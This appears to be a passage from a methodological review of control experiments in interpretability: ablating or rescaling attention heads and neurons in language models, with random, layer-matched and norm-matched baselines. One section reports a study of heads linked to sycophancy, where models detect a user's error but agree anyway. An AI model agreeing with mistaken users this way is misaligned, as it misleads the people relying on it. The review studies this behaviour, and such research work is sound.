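| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, colours | 32 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 1.54 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, sentiments | 8 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, quantities | 16 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.93 |

In Gemma3, reversing 32 random heads removed almost three quarters of the colour words, while reversing the 32 selected heads left slightly more than usual (1.06). The quality score shows that reversing the random heads had made the captions incoherent, and incoherent captions contain few colour words. Word count alone would therefore make the random heads look more important for colour than the selected ones.

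These results also show that the effect of scaling random heads by one factor is a poor guide to the effect of another. Amplifying 32 random heads in Gemma3 hardly affected caption quality, although reversing them ruined it. For sentiments in Qwen, amplification did more harm than reversal. For quantities in Qwen, the median quality was nearly the same at both factors, but the lower quartile was 0.89 at α = −1 and zero at α = 5, so amplifying some random sets destroyed the captions completely. Testing only reversal would have made these random sets of 16 heads look harmless.

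The size of the change doesn't predict which scaling factor does more damage. In Gemma3, amplification by 5 did much less damage than reversal, even though it is initially the larger change, adding 4c where reversal adds −2c.

For these two models, Basile and colleagues report only cases in which the selected heads kept caption quality above half its normal level, which leaves out four of the 18 combinations of model, word type and set size. They did not apply this requirement to the random sets, so the published comparison favors the selected heads somewhat more than the full one would. Kadem and Zheng describe the *Head Pursuit* experiments as strong validation of head-level interpretability and don't mention the exceptions in Gemma3 and Qwen.

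### Heads that connect an item with a culture

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, studied a narrower edit with many more random draws. They used questions from a benchmark on cultural appropriation. In one, a festival must choose a Feng Shui presenter from two equally experienced people, one Chinese and one Caucasian American. The model can pick (a) one person, (b) the other, or (c) either. Models mostly answer (c), but the benchmark counts the Chinese presenter as correct. Floro and Benedetto ask which heads help the model connect the item with the identity, without arguing that the benchmark's answer is right.

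For each prompt they compute

S = log [P(c) / (P(a) + P(b))],

which is higher when the model leans towards treating both people equally. Every prompt has a twin in which an unrelated identity replaces the related one. The difference is

ΔS = S(related identity present) − S(related identity absent),

and its average size over 847 such pairs, |ΔS|, is the binding strength. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, meaning the version with further training to follow instructions, S averages 2.98 when the related identity is present and 6.43 when it is absent, so the binding strength is 3.45. A constant preference for (c) affects both prompts and cancels out.

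To find candidate heads, Floro and Benedetto trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of prompt based on how much each head attends from the identities to the item. They used an L1 penalty to keep the number of heads small and retained heads that the classifier used in at least three of five splits of the data. This left two or three heads per model.

They then cut only the attention from the related identity to the item in these heads. This knockout lowered the binding strength in all four instruction-tuned models. As a control, they made the same cut in 100 random sets of heads per model, each with the same number of heads from the same layers.

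| Instruction-tuned model | Heads | Knockout of selected heads | Knockout of random heads, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3 | −23.5% | −0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | −13.2% | +0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −16.4% | 0.0 ± 0.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 2 | −12.3% | −0.2 ± 0.8% |

None of the 400 random draws lowered binding strength as much as the selected heads did. For each model, the rank p-value is 1/101 and the gap is more than ten standard deviations.

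### Did the random heads get an equal push?

Floro and Benedetto did not equalise the size of the push, and here it probably matters more than in *Head Pursuit*. Suppose an identity token gives a share w of its attention to the item and 1 − w to everything else. If v₁ is the average information from the item and v₂ the average from everything else, the head's normal output is

wv₁ + (1 − w)v₂.

After the cut, the remaining attention weights grow until they again add up to one, so the output becomes v₂. The cut has therefore removed

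w(v₁ − v₂).

If w is near zero, the knockout does almost nothing, whatever role the head plays. The classifier selected heads for their attention from identities to items, so w is probably substantial in them. Most random heads probably give the item little attention, which would have made their null result almost certain. Random heads with similar attention to the item, or with a removed vector of similar length, would be a much harder test.

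A second control partly compensates for this. In the same selected heads, Floro and Benedetto cut the attention from the unrelated identity to the item. This raised the binding strength by 5 to 6% in the instruction-tuned models, so disturbing these heads does not in itself weaken the binding. The two cuts may still differ in size, because the unrelated identity may attend less to the item.

Floro and Benedetto also acknowledge some circularity, since they selected heads that distinguish the two kinds of prompt and then tested them on the same distinction. The circularity is milder than the double dipping that Kriegeskorte and colleagues described, because the selection used attention patterns and the test measured the effect of a cut. But the random heads went through no such selection.

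Floro and Benedetto ran no random control on the base models. Cutting the same heads in these models lowered binding strength by 9.0 to 17.4%, and they infer that the mechanism arises before instruction tuning. They skipped the control because binding is so weak in base models that the comparison would be less sensitive, but weak binding is also a reason for caution about the main result. In the base version of Mistral-7B, the knockout lowered binding strength from 0.0438 to 0.0399. In the base version of Llama, cutting the related identity's attention gave a significant change of −14.5%, while cutting the unrelated identity's gave a nonsignificant change of +11.8%. Cutting random heads would show how often changes of this size occur by chance.

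### From knockout to amplification

Floro and Benedetto next varied the strength of the edit. Their α does not multiply the whole head, so this is not quite a rescaling edit as defined earlier. It multiplies only the part that the knockout removes:

new output = knockout output + α × (normal output − knockout output).

Setting α = 0 gives the knockout, α = 1 leaves the head unchanged, and α = 3 triples the contribution of that attention. The table gives the change in binding strength.

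| Model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | −23% | −9% | 0 | +8% | +9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | −13% | −5% | 0 | +5% | +7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instruction-tuned | −12% | −6% | 0 | +8% | +11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −16% | −5% | 0 | +2% | −2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −14% | −5% | 0 | +9% | +2% |

Tripling the contribution in Mistral-7B raises binding by 9%. If the effect were proportional to the change in the contribution, the increase would be about 46%, twice the 23% that the knockout removes. In both versions of Llama, binding rises at α = 2 and then falls, ending below where it started in the instruction-tuned version.

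Floro and Benedetto suggest that Llama's heads contribute more to retrieving cultural knowledge than to determining whether it is used. When they asked directly which identity goes with an item, the knockout weakened Llama's response by 31.1%, almost twice its effect on the festival-style decisions. This could explain the reversal, but so could a general disturbance from tripling part of a head's output. Amplifying random heads could help distinguish these explanations, but Floro and Benedetto only tested random heads with the knockout. The random heads' standard deviation of 0.8% therefore describes the effect of reducing their attention, and is not a baseline for the 11% gain in Mistral-Nemo, which came from tripling attention. If random heads give the item little attention, amplifying that attention would probably also do little, so this control too would need random heads whose output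 changes by a similar amount.

The lack of a control for amplification also affects the practical result. When the four instruction-tuned models wrote out their answers, α = 3 raised accuracy on cultural questions by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points and lowered it on neutral questions by 0.6 to 1.7. The right answer to neutral questions is (c), so an edit that only made models less likely to choose (c) would help on cultural questions and hurt on neutral ones, without involving culture. At α = 5 the drop on neutral questions grew to about 2 points in three models and 5 in Llama, as one would expect if some of the effect is a general shift away from (c). Amplifying random heads would show how far amplification alone moves models away from (c).

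### Why every scaling factor needs its own control

A transformer normalises the residual stream to a roughly fixed length before each layer uses it. If a researcher multiplies a head's output c by a very large α, αc makes up most of the stream, and normalisation shrinks everything else in it. A head can therefore strengthen a behaviour at a moderate α and wreck it at a high one, and a random head can also wreck it if amplified enough. The α at which this happens depends on the length and direction of c, so it differs between heads.

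*Instruction Anchor* (2026) studies heads that help a model follow an instruction about whether to trust a picture or a conflicting text. Amplifying 30 selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B made it follow the instruction in about 60% of the cases where it had previously failed. Amplifying 30 random heads, not matched by layer, had smaller effects. Performance rose with the scaling factor α and then levelled off, but at α = 18 the model almost never followed the instruction. The published scores for α from 8 to 18 cover only the selected heads, so they don't show whether amplifying random heads causes a collapse at the same point.

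Reversal and amplification can also have effects of very different sizes. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tested prompts that contradict a fact, for example by naming London as the capital of Poland. In Pythia-1.4b, multiplying one head's output by −0.7 cut the rate of answers from memory from 43% to 4%, while amplifying the same head raised it only to 50%. The study had tuned both factors on a small set of examples. A control for the reversal would be little help in judging the amplification, where even the selected head has a modest effect and random heads might come close to it.

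For smaller changes, the effect of one scaling factor may be predictable from the effects of others. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, set neurons that carry a model's true-or-false verdict to a series of values and measured how later components responded. The responses were nearly linear between a neuron's normal value on a statement and its value on a twin statement with the opposite answer. Lines fitted at three points predicted the responses at two others fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 in the four model families. Beyond the twin's value, the responses levelled off.

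This scale differs from the factor α. Setting a neuron to zero (α = 0) puts it at a different point on the scale for each prompt, so the same α can be a mild change for one component and an extreme one for another. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly neurons, and the linear relationship may not hold for sets of heads. Still, the result suggests that a control at α = 0.5 is a reasonable guide to α = 0.75 but a poor one to α = −1 or α = 5, which can push outputs well outside their normal range.

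*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how to collect a control at each scaling strength. It studies backup heads in GPT-2 small, which contribute more when the main heads that normally do a job are missing. The study scaled the main heads by α = 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and compared the backup heads with matched random heads at each step. The backup heads' output grew steadily to 1.15 times its original length, while the random heads' output reached only 1.006 times. The study always scaled down the same main heads, so the random heads are a control for which heads respond.

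To test the edit itself, the researcher would rescale each random set at every factor and plot its results as a curve beside the selected set's. In Llama, this would mean amplifying random pairs of heads by α = 2 and α = 3, using pairs with comparable attention to the item. If their curves also turned down at α = 3, the reversal would more likely come from the strength of the edit than from anything particular to the two cultural heads.

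## Sycophancy and lying heads compared with heads of equal weight

The layer-matched controls for colour heads and cultural heads leave open whether the selected heads had larger effects only because they write longer vectors into the residual stream. A norm-matched control could in principle address this by making the random heads' change to the residual stream equally large.

### Finding the matching factor

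Rescaling the selected head by α adds (α − 1)c to the residual stream, and rescaling a control head k by α_k adds (α_k − 1)c_k, where c and c_k are the heads' usual outputs. The two changes have the same length, and either amplify both heads or weaken both, when

α_k − 1 = (α − 1) × ‖c‖ / ‖c_k‖,

where ‖c‖ is the length, or norm, of c.

Suppose the selected head's output has norm 6 and the control's has norm 1.5, a ratio of 4. Doubling the selected head adds a vector of length 6. To match this, the control must add four extra copies of its own output, so α_k = 5. Zeroing the selected head removes a vector of length 6, but zeroing the control removes only one of length 1.5. The formula gives α_k = 1 − 4 = −3, so the control's output must be reversed and tripled.

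When the control head's output is shorter than the selected head's, matching a zeroed head always requires a negative α_k, which reverses the control head's output. Even a head that writes nothing is somewhat unusual, and one that writes triple its output in reverse is further from anything in training, so the later layers may fail for that reason alone. This probably makes the control too harsh. If the selected head still has a much larger effect, that is strong evidence that its effect is specific, but a tie doesn't show that the selected head is ordinary.

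Picking control heads whose norms are already close to the selected head's is easier. If the selected head has norm 6 and the control has norm 5, matching the effect of zeroing the selected head requires scaling the control by α_k = −0.2, which is nearly the same edit as zeroing it. Finding enough of these controls is difficult, since a selection method that favours large heads may have already selected most of the large heads in a layer.

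The vector c varies from token to token, so a fixed α_k can equalise the push only on average. When several heads are rescaled, the total push also depends on the directions of their outputs. Four heads that each write a vector of length 6 push by 24 if the vectors all point the same way, but only by 12 if they are at right angles to each other. Random heads are probably closer to the second case, while heads selected for one behaviour may be closer to the first, so random controls matched head by head could push half as hard in total. Some studies of steering vectors match edits by how much they disrupt the model's output, rather than by length.

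### Heads that respond to wrong answers

Pandey investigated whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake registers the error internally. In one set of prompts, a user proposes an answer to a TriviaQA question and asks if it is correct. In another, built from different questions, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. For each head, Pandey averaged the short activation vector at the last token over prompts with wrong answers (v_wrong) and over prompts with right ones (v_right), then scored the head by

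‖W(v_wrong − v_right)‖,

where W is the head's block of the output projection. The score measures how much a wrong answer changes what the head writes.

In a model with N heads, Pandey listed the √N highest-scoring heads for each kind of prompt and compared the lists. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list has 15. The two lists shared 13 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models, the shared heads made up 40 to 87% of each list.

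Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma raised its rate of agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements changed only from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that something is wrong, which normally reduces agreement, and that sycophantic models detect the error but agree anyway.

Because such a score favours heads with large output weights, Pandey ran the norm-matched control in six models. The table shows how far each edit shifted the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for two opposing answers. Positive numbers appear to mean a shift towards agreeing with the user. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the norm-matched heads' effect as a share of the selected heads' effect.

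| Model | Number of heads | Selected | Norm-matched | Count-matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 | 69% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 | 1% |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 | not reported | −57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 | 4% |

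In four of the five models with both controls, heads matched on weight norm had a larger effect than heads matched only on count, from about 3 times as large in Gemma to roughly 30 times in Mistral. With only the count-matched control, Mistral's selected heads would have looked 45 times as powerful as ordinary heads, but they are about 1.5 times as powerful as heads of equal weight.

Pandey concludes that the results rule out weight size as the cause. That is reasonable for Gemma and Llama, where the norm-matched heads reproduce little of the effect. In Mistral, they reproduce more than two thirds of it, and the remaining 0.14 is reported without a margin of error.

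The Phi-4 result is hard to interpret because the norm-matched heads produced a shift more than half as large as the selected heads did (−0.56 against +0.99), in the opposite direction. Pandey counts this difference in direction in favour of the selected heads. But if one random set can move the model by −0.56, another might well move it by +0.56 or more, which would make the selected heads' +0.99 less remarkable. Judging this requires the spread of shifts across individual random sets, because large shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The published comparison gives only one number per model.

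It is also not quite certain which edit produced the numbers. Pandey introduces the experiment as a repeat of an earlier one, which inserted activations from prompts with right answers, but the caption defines the shift as the effect of zeroing. Zeroing seems more likely, because the earlier experiment gave a shift of −0.31 in Qwen and this one gives −1.64.

### Specific heads with an uncertain role

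Zeroing the selected heads in Qwen lowered its rate of agreement with mistaken users by 61 percentage points, while zeroing norm-matched heads changed it very little, so the effect looks highly specific to the selected heads. But if those heads suppress agreement, zeroing them should make the model agree more. Qwen already agreed with every mistaken user in the test, so its agreement rate could not rise, but a large drop is still the opposite of the expected effect. The heads clearly matter in Qwen, but they don't seem to do the same thing there as in Gemma.

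The evidence from Llama-3.3-70B is mixed too. Replacing the outputs of its 51 selected heads with their averages raised the agreement rate by only 3 points, compared with zero for random heads. Redundancy, which Pandey suggests for the similar null result in Llama-3.1-70B, explains this better than the low starting rate of 3.5%, which Pandey blames here. A rate that low has plenty of room to rise, and it rose by 27 points when Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the residual stream.

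In Gemma, the main doubt is whether the heads affect sycophancy in particular or just the tendency to say yes. Pandey found that the direction they write raises the scores of words like "neither" and "none" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other. Zeroing heads that write towards "no" would make the model say yes more often, including to users who are right. The true-or-false test is a weak check on this because, if half the statements are true, a model that called everything true would score 50%, which is what Qwen scored both before and after the edit. Gemma scored well above that, at 69%, so its steady accuracy is better evidence that the edit leaves factual judgement intact. A more direct test for a general shift towards yes would be to measure how often the model agrees with correct users after zeroing the selected heads and, separately, the norm-matched heads.

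### Equal weights, unequal pushes

Pandey matched the norm of W, but the length of a head's output, c = Wz, also depends on its activation vector z. Suppose two heads have matrices that double the length of any vector, and their activation vectors have lengths 3 and 0.75. The heads then write vectors of length 6 and 1.5, as in the example above. Zeroing the first head changes the residual stream four times as much as zeroing the second, even though their weight norms are equal.

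This probably favours the selected heads. A head gets a high score from some combination of large output weights and activations that change a lot when the answer is wrong. Matching on W controls for the weights but not for the changes in activation, so the shares in the table may understate how much of the effect comes from size.

The norm of W can also change without changing what the head does. Each head computes z with another set of weights, the value matrix, so doubling the value matrix and halving W leaves the head's output unchanged but halves the norm that the control is supposed to match. Training may keep the two matrices roughly in balance, but this isn't guaranteed. Matching on ‖c‖ itself avoids both problems and only requires running the model on some prompts.

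In *Borrowed Geometry*, one head's advantage over its controls shrank sharply when the controls were matched on output weights instead of activations. This may have more to do with which heads happened to have similar weights than with a general tendency for heads with larger output weights to do more harm when removed. Across the 32 heads in that layer, output-weight norm, activation norm, activation variability and a text-copying score together explained only 15% of the variation in harm, and four meaningless predictors would explain about 13% by chance (4/31).

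### Matching on six features

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, matched heads on much more than size. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", a fully trained model predicts "Mary". Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model prefers the repeated name, "John", and picks the right name only 32% of the time.

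To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output separately and kept the 21 of the model's 144 heads whose replacement improved the prediction on two measures. They then used new names and sentence templates, and replaced each of these heads' final-token output with that head's average output on prompts without a repeated name. This is mean ablation, but the control would work equally well for a rescaling edit.

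For every selected head, they ranked the other heads in its layer by similarity on six features:

- attention from the final token to the first mention of the repeated name;
- attention to its second mention;
- attention to the other name;
- the norm of the head's output at the final token;
- how strongly that output directly favours the repeated name;
- how much the information that the head carries from the first mention depends on which name is there.

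They put the features on a common scale within each layer, measured similarity by Euclidean distance, and built 200 control sets from the closest matches. They also ran the test on a second, separately trained model. The table shows the improvement from replacing each set's outputs.

| Model | The right name's lead over | Selected set | Range of 200 control sets | Rank p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
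| Official | the repeated name | +1.092 | −0.023 to +0.056 | 0.005 |
| Official | the stronger of two wrong names | +0.410 | −0.023 to +0.054 | 0.005 |
| Retrained | the repeated name | +0.319 | −0.007 to +0.316 | 0.005 |
| Retrained | the stronger of two wrong names | +0.240 | −0.016 to +0.250 | 0.015 |

Both models have a p-value of 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 draws (1/201), but the selected set's effect is almost 20 times that of the best control set in the official model and only 1% larger in the retrained model. On the stricter measure, the retrained model's p-value is 0.015 (3/201), so two control sets did at least as well as the selected heads.

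The clear result in the official model is partly due to how the control sets were built. Every head that passed the screening went into the selected set, so the controls contain only heads that failed it. Replacing any one of these heads had already failed to improve at least one of the two measures, so it isn't surprising that replacing many of them together does little. The retrained model's controls were also heads that had failed the screening, which makes it more striking that one set of them did as well as the selected heads, perhaps because heads have different effects together than they do separately.

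The matches may also be loose. In the official model, the selected set includes four of the twelve heads in each of layers 4 and 9, which leaves only eight candidate controls per layer. Since the distance combines all six features, a control head can also count as similar because of its attention even if it writes a noticeably shorter vector.

Another experiment in the same study shows how much a norm-matched control can change a conclusion. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John", across several layers, with its state from a prompt that had a different name there. This increased the correct name's lead by 0.953. Random vectors of the same length increased it by 0.920, or 97% as much. They rightly conclude that the improvement comes from disrupting the original state at that position and has little to do with the substituted name.

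### One matched head for each selected head

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a set of tests for methods that choose interventions, used a simpler design in Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts pair keys with values and then repeat one key. For example, after "A red, B blue, C green" and a later "B", the model should answer "blue". Erramilli ranked all 784 heads by their attention to the right value, replaced the outputs of the top 32 one at a time on separate prompts, and selected eight. Erramilli then paired each selected head with a control head from the same layer and the same group of heads that share keys and values, chosen by its attention and by how close its output norm was to the selected head's.

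On 256 further prompts, replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages lowered the right answer's lead by 3.454, while doing the same to the controls lowered it by 0.170, or 5% as much. Zeroing the selected heads lowered the lead by 4.080, and zeroing the controls lowered it by 0.528, or 13% as much. Switching from averages to zeros therefore about tripled the controls' effect but increased the selected heads' effect by only 18%. This fits the concern that zeroing does some damage regardless of which heads are zeroed. It also means that a control run with one kind of removal can't replace a control run with the other.

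Output norm is a better quantity to match than output weight, and small differences in size can't easily explain a gap this wide. However, Erramilli describes the controls as low-induction heads, meaning heads that show little of the attention pattern needed for copying. They test whether any head of similar size in the same place would have the same effect, but unlike the controls in Pythia, they don't test this for other heads that attend to the right answer.

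The 95% confidence interval for the difference under averaging, 3.053 to 3.520, accounts only for variation among prompts. The experiment used one set of control heads, and another set could have given a different result. Qwen2.5-7B has seven heads in each group, so each control has at most six candidates, few enough for a researcher to test them all and report the full range.

### Neurons that every task depends on

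Size is an even bigger problem when a study selects components for being highly active. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for "keystone neurons", which a model needs for everything. A "neuron" here is a row or column of any weight matrix in the attention or feed-forward layers. They ran each model on four prompts (general knowledge, mathematics, code and a problem in Chinese), found the neurons that were among the most active on all four, and zeroed more and more of them until performance collapsed.

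In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 selected neurons out of more than 1.2 million reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. Guessing would score higher on a multiple-choice test, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Ji and colleagues had to zero about 144,000 random neurons, 1,600 times as many, to get the same effect.

They also rescaled the keystone neurons in two Qwen2.5 models by a range of factors α, and did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The studies of colour and cultural heads lack this comparison. Performance dropped steeply on both sides of α = 1 for the keystone neurons, but stayed fairly steady for the random neurons until the factors became extreme.

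Under the matching rule, we would expect a difference like this from size alone. If a keystone neuron writes a vector 50 times as long as a random neuron's, then rescaling it by 1.1 gives the same size of push as rescaling the random neuron by 6. The random neurons' curve would look flat near α = 1 even if both kinds of neuron were equally important for their size. Plotting both curves against the length of the push, instead of against α, would show how much of the difference is not due to size.

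Ji and colleagues controlled for weight size by zeroing an equal number of neurons with large weight norms. The table shows accuracy on two of the four benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Unedited | Random neurons | High-norm neurons | Keystone neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 71.3% | 70.6% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 49.6% | 48.6% | 29.5% | 0% |
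| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 75.7% | 74.5% | 45.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 74.8% | 68.8% | 10.8% | 0% |

High-norm neurons don't reproduce the complete collapse, as Ji and colleagues point out. But in Qwen they reproduce 40% of the loss in general knowledge and 86% of the loss in mathematics, far more than random neurons do. As with the sycophancy heads, the controls were matched on weights, although the original components were selected by their activations. A closer control would use equally active neurons outside the keystone set, perhaps ones that are highly active on only one or two kinds of prompt.

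To check that zeroing itself wasn't the cause, Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron with a random one from the same layer and weight matrix. Accuracy again fell to zero in both models. This result is less informative than it seems, because an ordinary neuron is much less active than a keystone neuron, so the swap removes most of the original signal, much as zeroing does.

Their most convincing evidence against a pure size effect comes from freezing each keystone neuron in Llama at its own average activation. Accuracy still fell to zero, even though this should change the activations much less than zeroing does, because keystone neurons vary relatively little from token to token. However, the procedure for finding the neurons averages absolute values. If the frozen values were calculated the same way, neurons with negative activations would have had their signs reversed, which is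 a larger change than zeroing.

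## Copying heads and mathematics heads: is the target task hurt more than other tasks?

Zeroing the keystone neurons did far more harm than zeroing random ones, but on every benchmark. Only a test on an off-target task can distinguish such neurons from those that serve a single ability, and the result can depend on which task is chosen. Huang found heads in GPT-2 small that clearly matter for copying but also affect arithmetic. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found heads in a larger model whose removal severely impairs mathematical performance but barely affects general benchmarks.

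### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Before comparing tasks, Huang had to fix code that zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the projection had mixed the heads. The code set 64 of the output's 768 numbers to zero. Each number is a sum over all twelve heads, so the edit deleted a twelfth of the entries in every head's contribution instead of the intended head's whole contribution. This explains why its effects barely correlated with those of the correct edit. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads under the two edits again did not overlap.

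Random controls might not expose this error, because some slices of the output matter more than others. The five most important slices could easily have a larger effect than random slices, even on held-out data. To guard against the error, Huang uses automatic tests to confirm that the edit zeroes the chosen head's short vector and nothing else, and that switching the edit off restores the original output. For other values of α, a researcher can also check that the attention layer's output changes by exactly (α − 1)c.

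### Measuring harm at 0% and 99.5% accuracy

In the copying task, the model is given four common words and then the first three again. After "river chair music stone. river chair music", it should predict "stone". GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of these right. An edit lowers this accuracy only if the right word is no longer the model's top prediction. The off-target task is adding two numbers between 1 and 20, where the model's accuracy is already zero.

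An edit can lower the log-probability of the right answer in both tasks. Losing one nat divides the probability by e, or about 2.7. GPT-2 small averages −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, which correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%. A probability of 44% is usually enough to make the right answer the most likely word, so an edit could reduce it considerably without changing any answers.

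### Copying heads that also affect arithmetic

Removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats on the held-out copying examples. This reduces the word's probability by about a third, whereas removing a random head reduced it by 3% on average and removing a layer-matched head by 5%. Huang removed heads only one at a time and built the control sets by averaging these single-head effects, so 1,000 draws took almost no extra computation. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when all five heads are removed at once.

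The table gives the drops in nats for both models. The arithmetic figures follow from the other two rows for the selected heads.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Selected heads, arithmetic | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| Selected heads, specificity contrast | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
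| Random heads, average contrast | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Random heads, 5th to 95th percentile of contrast | −0.130 to 0.163 | −0.159 to 0.222 |
| Rank p-value for the contrast | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, removing the selected heads hurts arithmetic about two thirds as much as copying. The p-value of 0.078 means that 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a specificity contrast at least as large, although none had as large an effect on copying. This is possible because removing a head can also improve a score. For example, in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), removing a few heads from SmolLM3 raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. A set that slightly hurts copying and improves arithmetic gets a high contrast, so researchers should report both effects as well as the difference.

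The contrast also grows with the overall size of the effect. In GPT-2 small, the selected heads' effect on copying is 14 times that of random heads. If the random heads' average contrast of 0.011 grew in the same proportion, it would be about 0.16, slightly more than the selected heads' 0.139. By this rough measure, the selected heads are no more specific to copying than the average head. In DistilGPT2, the same calculation gives 0.17, far below the selected heads' 0.492.

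Huang then repeated the GPT-2 small experiment once with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The selected heads again had a larger effect on copying than every control set, but the contrast fell to 0.056 and its p-value rose to 0.274. Huang reasonably concludes that there is solid evidence that the heads affect copying, but not that the effect is specific to copying.

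The positions of the heads are another reason for doubt, because three of the five are in the first layer and one is in the second. In the copying mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, a later head uses information from an earlier one, so a first-layer head can't do the copying alone. It might prepare information for a later head or do something that nearly every task needs. Layer-matched sets would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Huang compared the contrast only with random sets from the whole model. An early position doesn't rule out specificity, since three of the five heads in DistilGPT2 are also in the first layer.

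### Is a task that the model can't do a fair comparison?

GPT-2 small gives the right sum a probability of about 1 in 1,700, and losing 0.273 nats lowers this to about 1 in 2,200. The model could hardly add before the edit, so this is not really damage to arithmetic. The edit may just have made the model less likely to predict a number of about the right size after the equals sign.

A task like this is better for detecting unspecific heads than for confirming specific ones. The drop in GPT-2 small is evidence that the selected heads affect text that requires no copying. But DistilGPT2 also gets every sum wrong, so it had almost no arithmetic ability for the edit to damage, and the small drop there doesn't show that removing its heads would leave other abilities intact.

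Log-probability is also more sensitive when the probability is low. If an edit reduces the model's raw score for the right answer by a small amount δ, the log-probability falls by about (1 − p)δ, where p is the answer's probability. That is almost δ for arithmetic but only 0.56δ for copying, where p is about 0.44. An edit with the same effect on both raw scores would therefore appear to hurt arithmetic nearly twice as much. Because of this, the weak contrast in GPT-2 small counts somewhat less against a specific effect, although the same bias affects the random sets.

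A grammar task such as subject–verb agreement would be a fairer off-target task for this model, because the model can do it and it doesn't require repeating an earlier word. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on pairs of similar questions with different answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. It scored 77% on language tasks, including subject–verb agreement, but 3% on arithmetic, logic and code, where guessing would give 25%. On these reasoning tasks, it mostly favoured the same answer to both questions.

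### Mathematics heads in a model that can do mathematics

Llama-3.1-8B scores 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so its accuracy on the target task can drop substantially. Bair and colleagues ran the model 100 times on 100 of these problems, zeroing a different 2% of its 1,024 heads each time. They used a regression with an L1 penalty to estimate how much removing each head lowered accuracy, and zeroed the five heads with the largest estimated effects.

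The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column is for a single head in the second layer, which Bair and colleagues call L1H29.

| Benchmark | Unedited accuracy | Five mathematics heads | Five random heads, mean ± standard deviation | L1H29 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5% | −40.6 | −6.0 ± 5.8 | −77.3 |
| Arithmetic | 85.3% | −60.2 | +0.9 ± 3.9 | −85.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 ± 0.5 | −49.3 |
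| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 84.1% | −0.8 | −0.5 ± 0.1 | −25.2 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 55.2% | −1.5 | −2.8 ± 3.5 | −32.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68.0% | −0.5 | −0.2 ± 0.4 | −44.8 |
| MBPP (writing code) | 58.4% | not reported | −1.2 ± 2.3 | −58.4 |

Removing the mathematics heads lowers the average on the four general benchmarks (HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC and MMLU) by about one point, which is no more than removing random heads does. The specificity contrast is about 40 points for the mathematics heads and 5 for the random ones. The random heads' contrast isn't zero because GSM8K is more fragile than the general benchmarks. On GSM8K the model has to write out several steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong, whereas the other four only require it to choose among given options.

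The results on Arithmetic show that this fragility can't explain the main finding. Bair and colleagues group Arithmetic with the multiple-choice benchmarks, and removing random heads doesn't lower its score, but removing the heads selected on GSM8K lowers it by 60 points. Removing the heads selected on Arithmetic also lowers the GSM8K score, by 37 points. Two of the selected heads account for most of the damage to GSM8K, and an earlier study independently found that they attend to the first and second numbers in a sum. The result doesn't depend on zeroing the heads' outputs, since replacing them with averages still lowered GSM8K by 36 points and the general benchmarks by 1.

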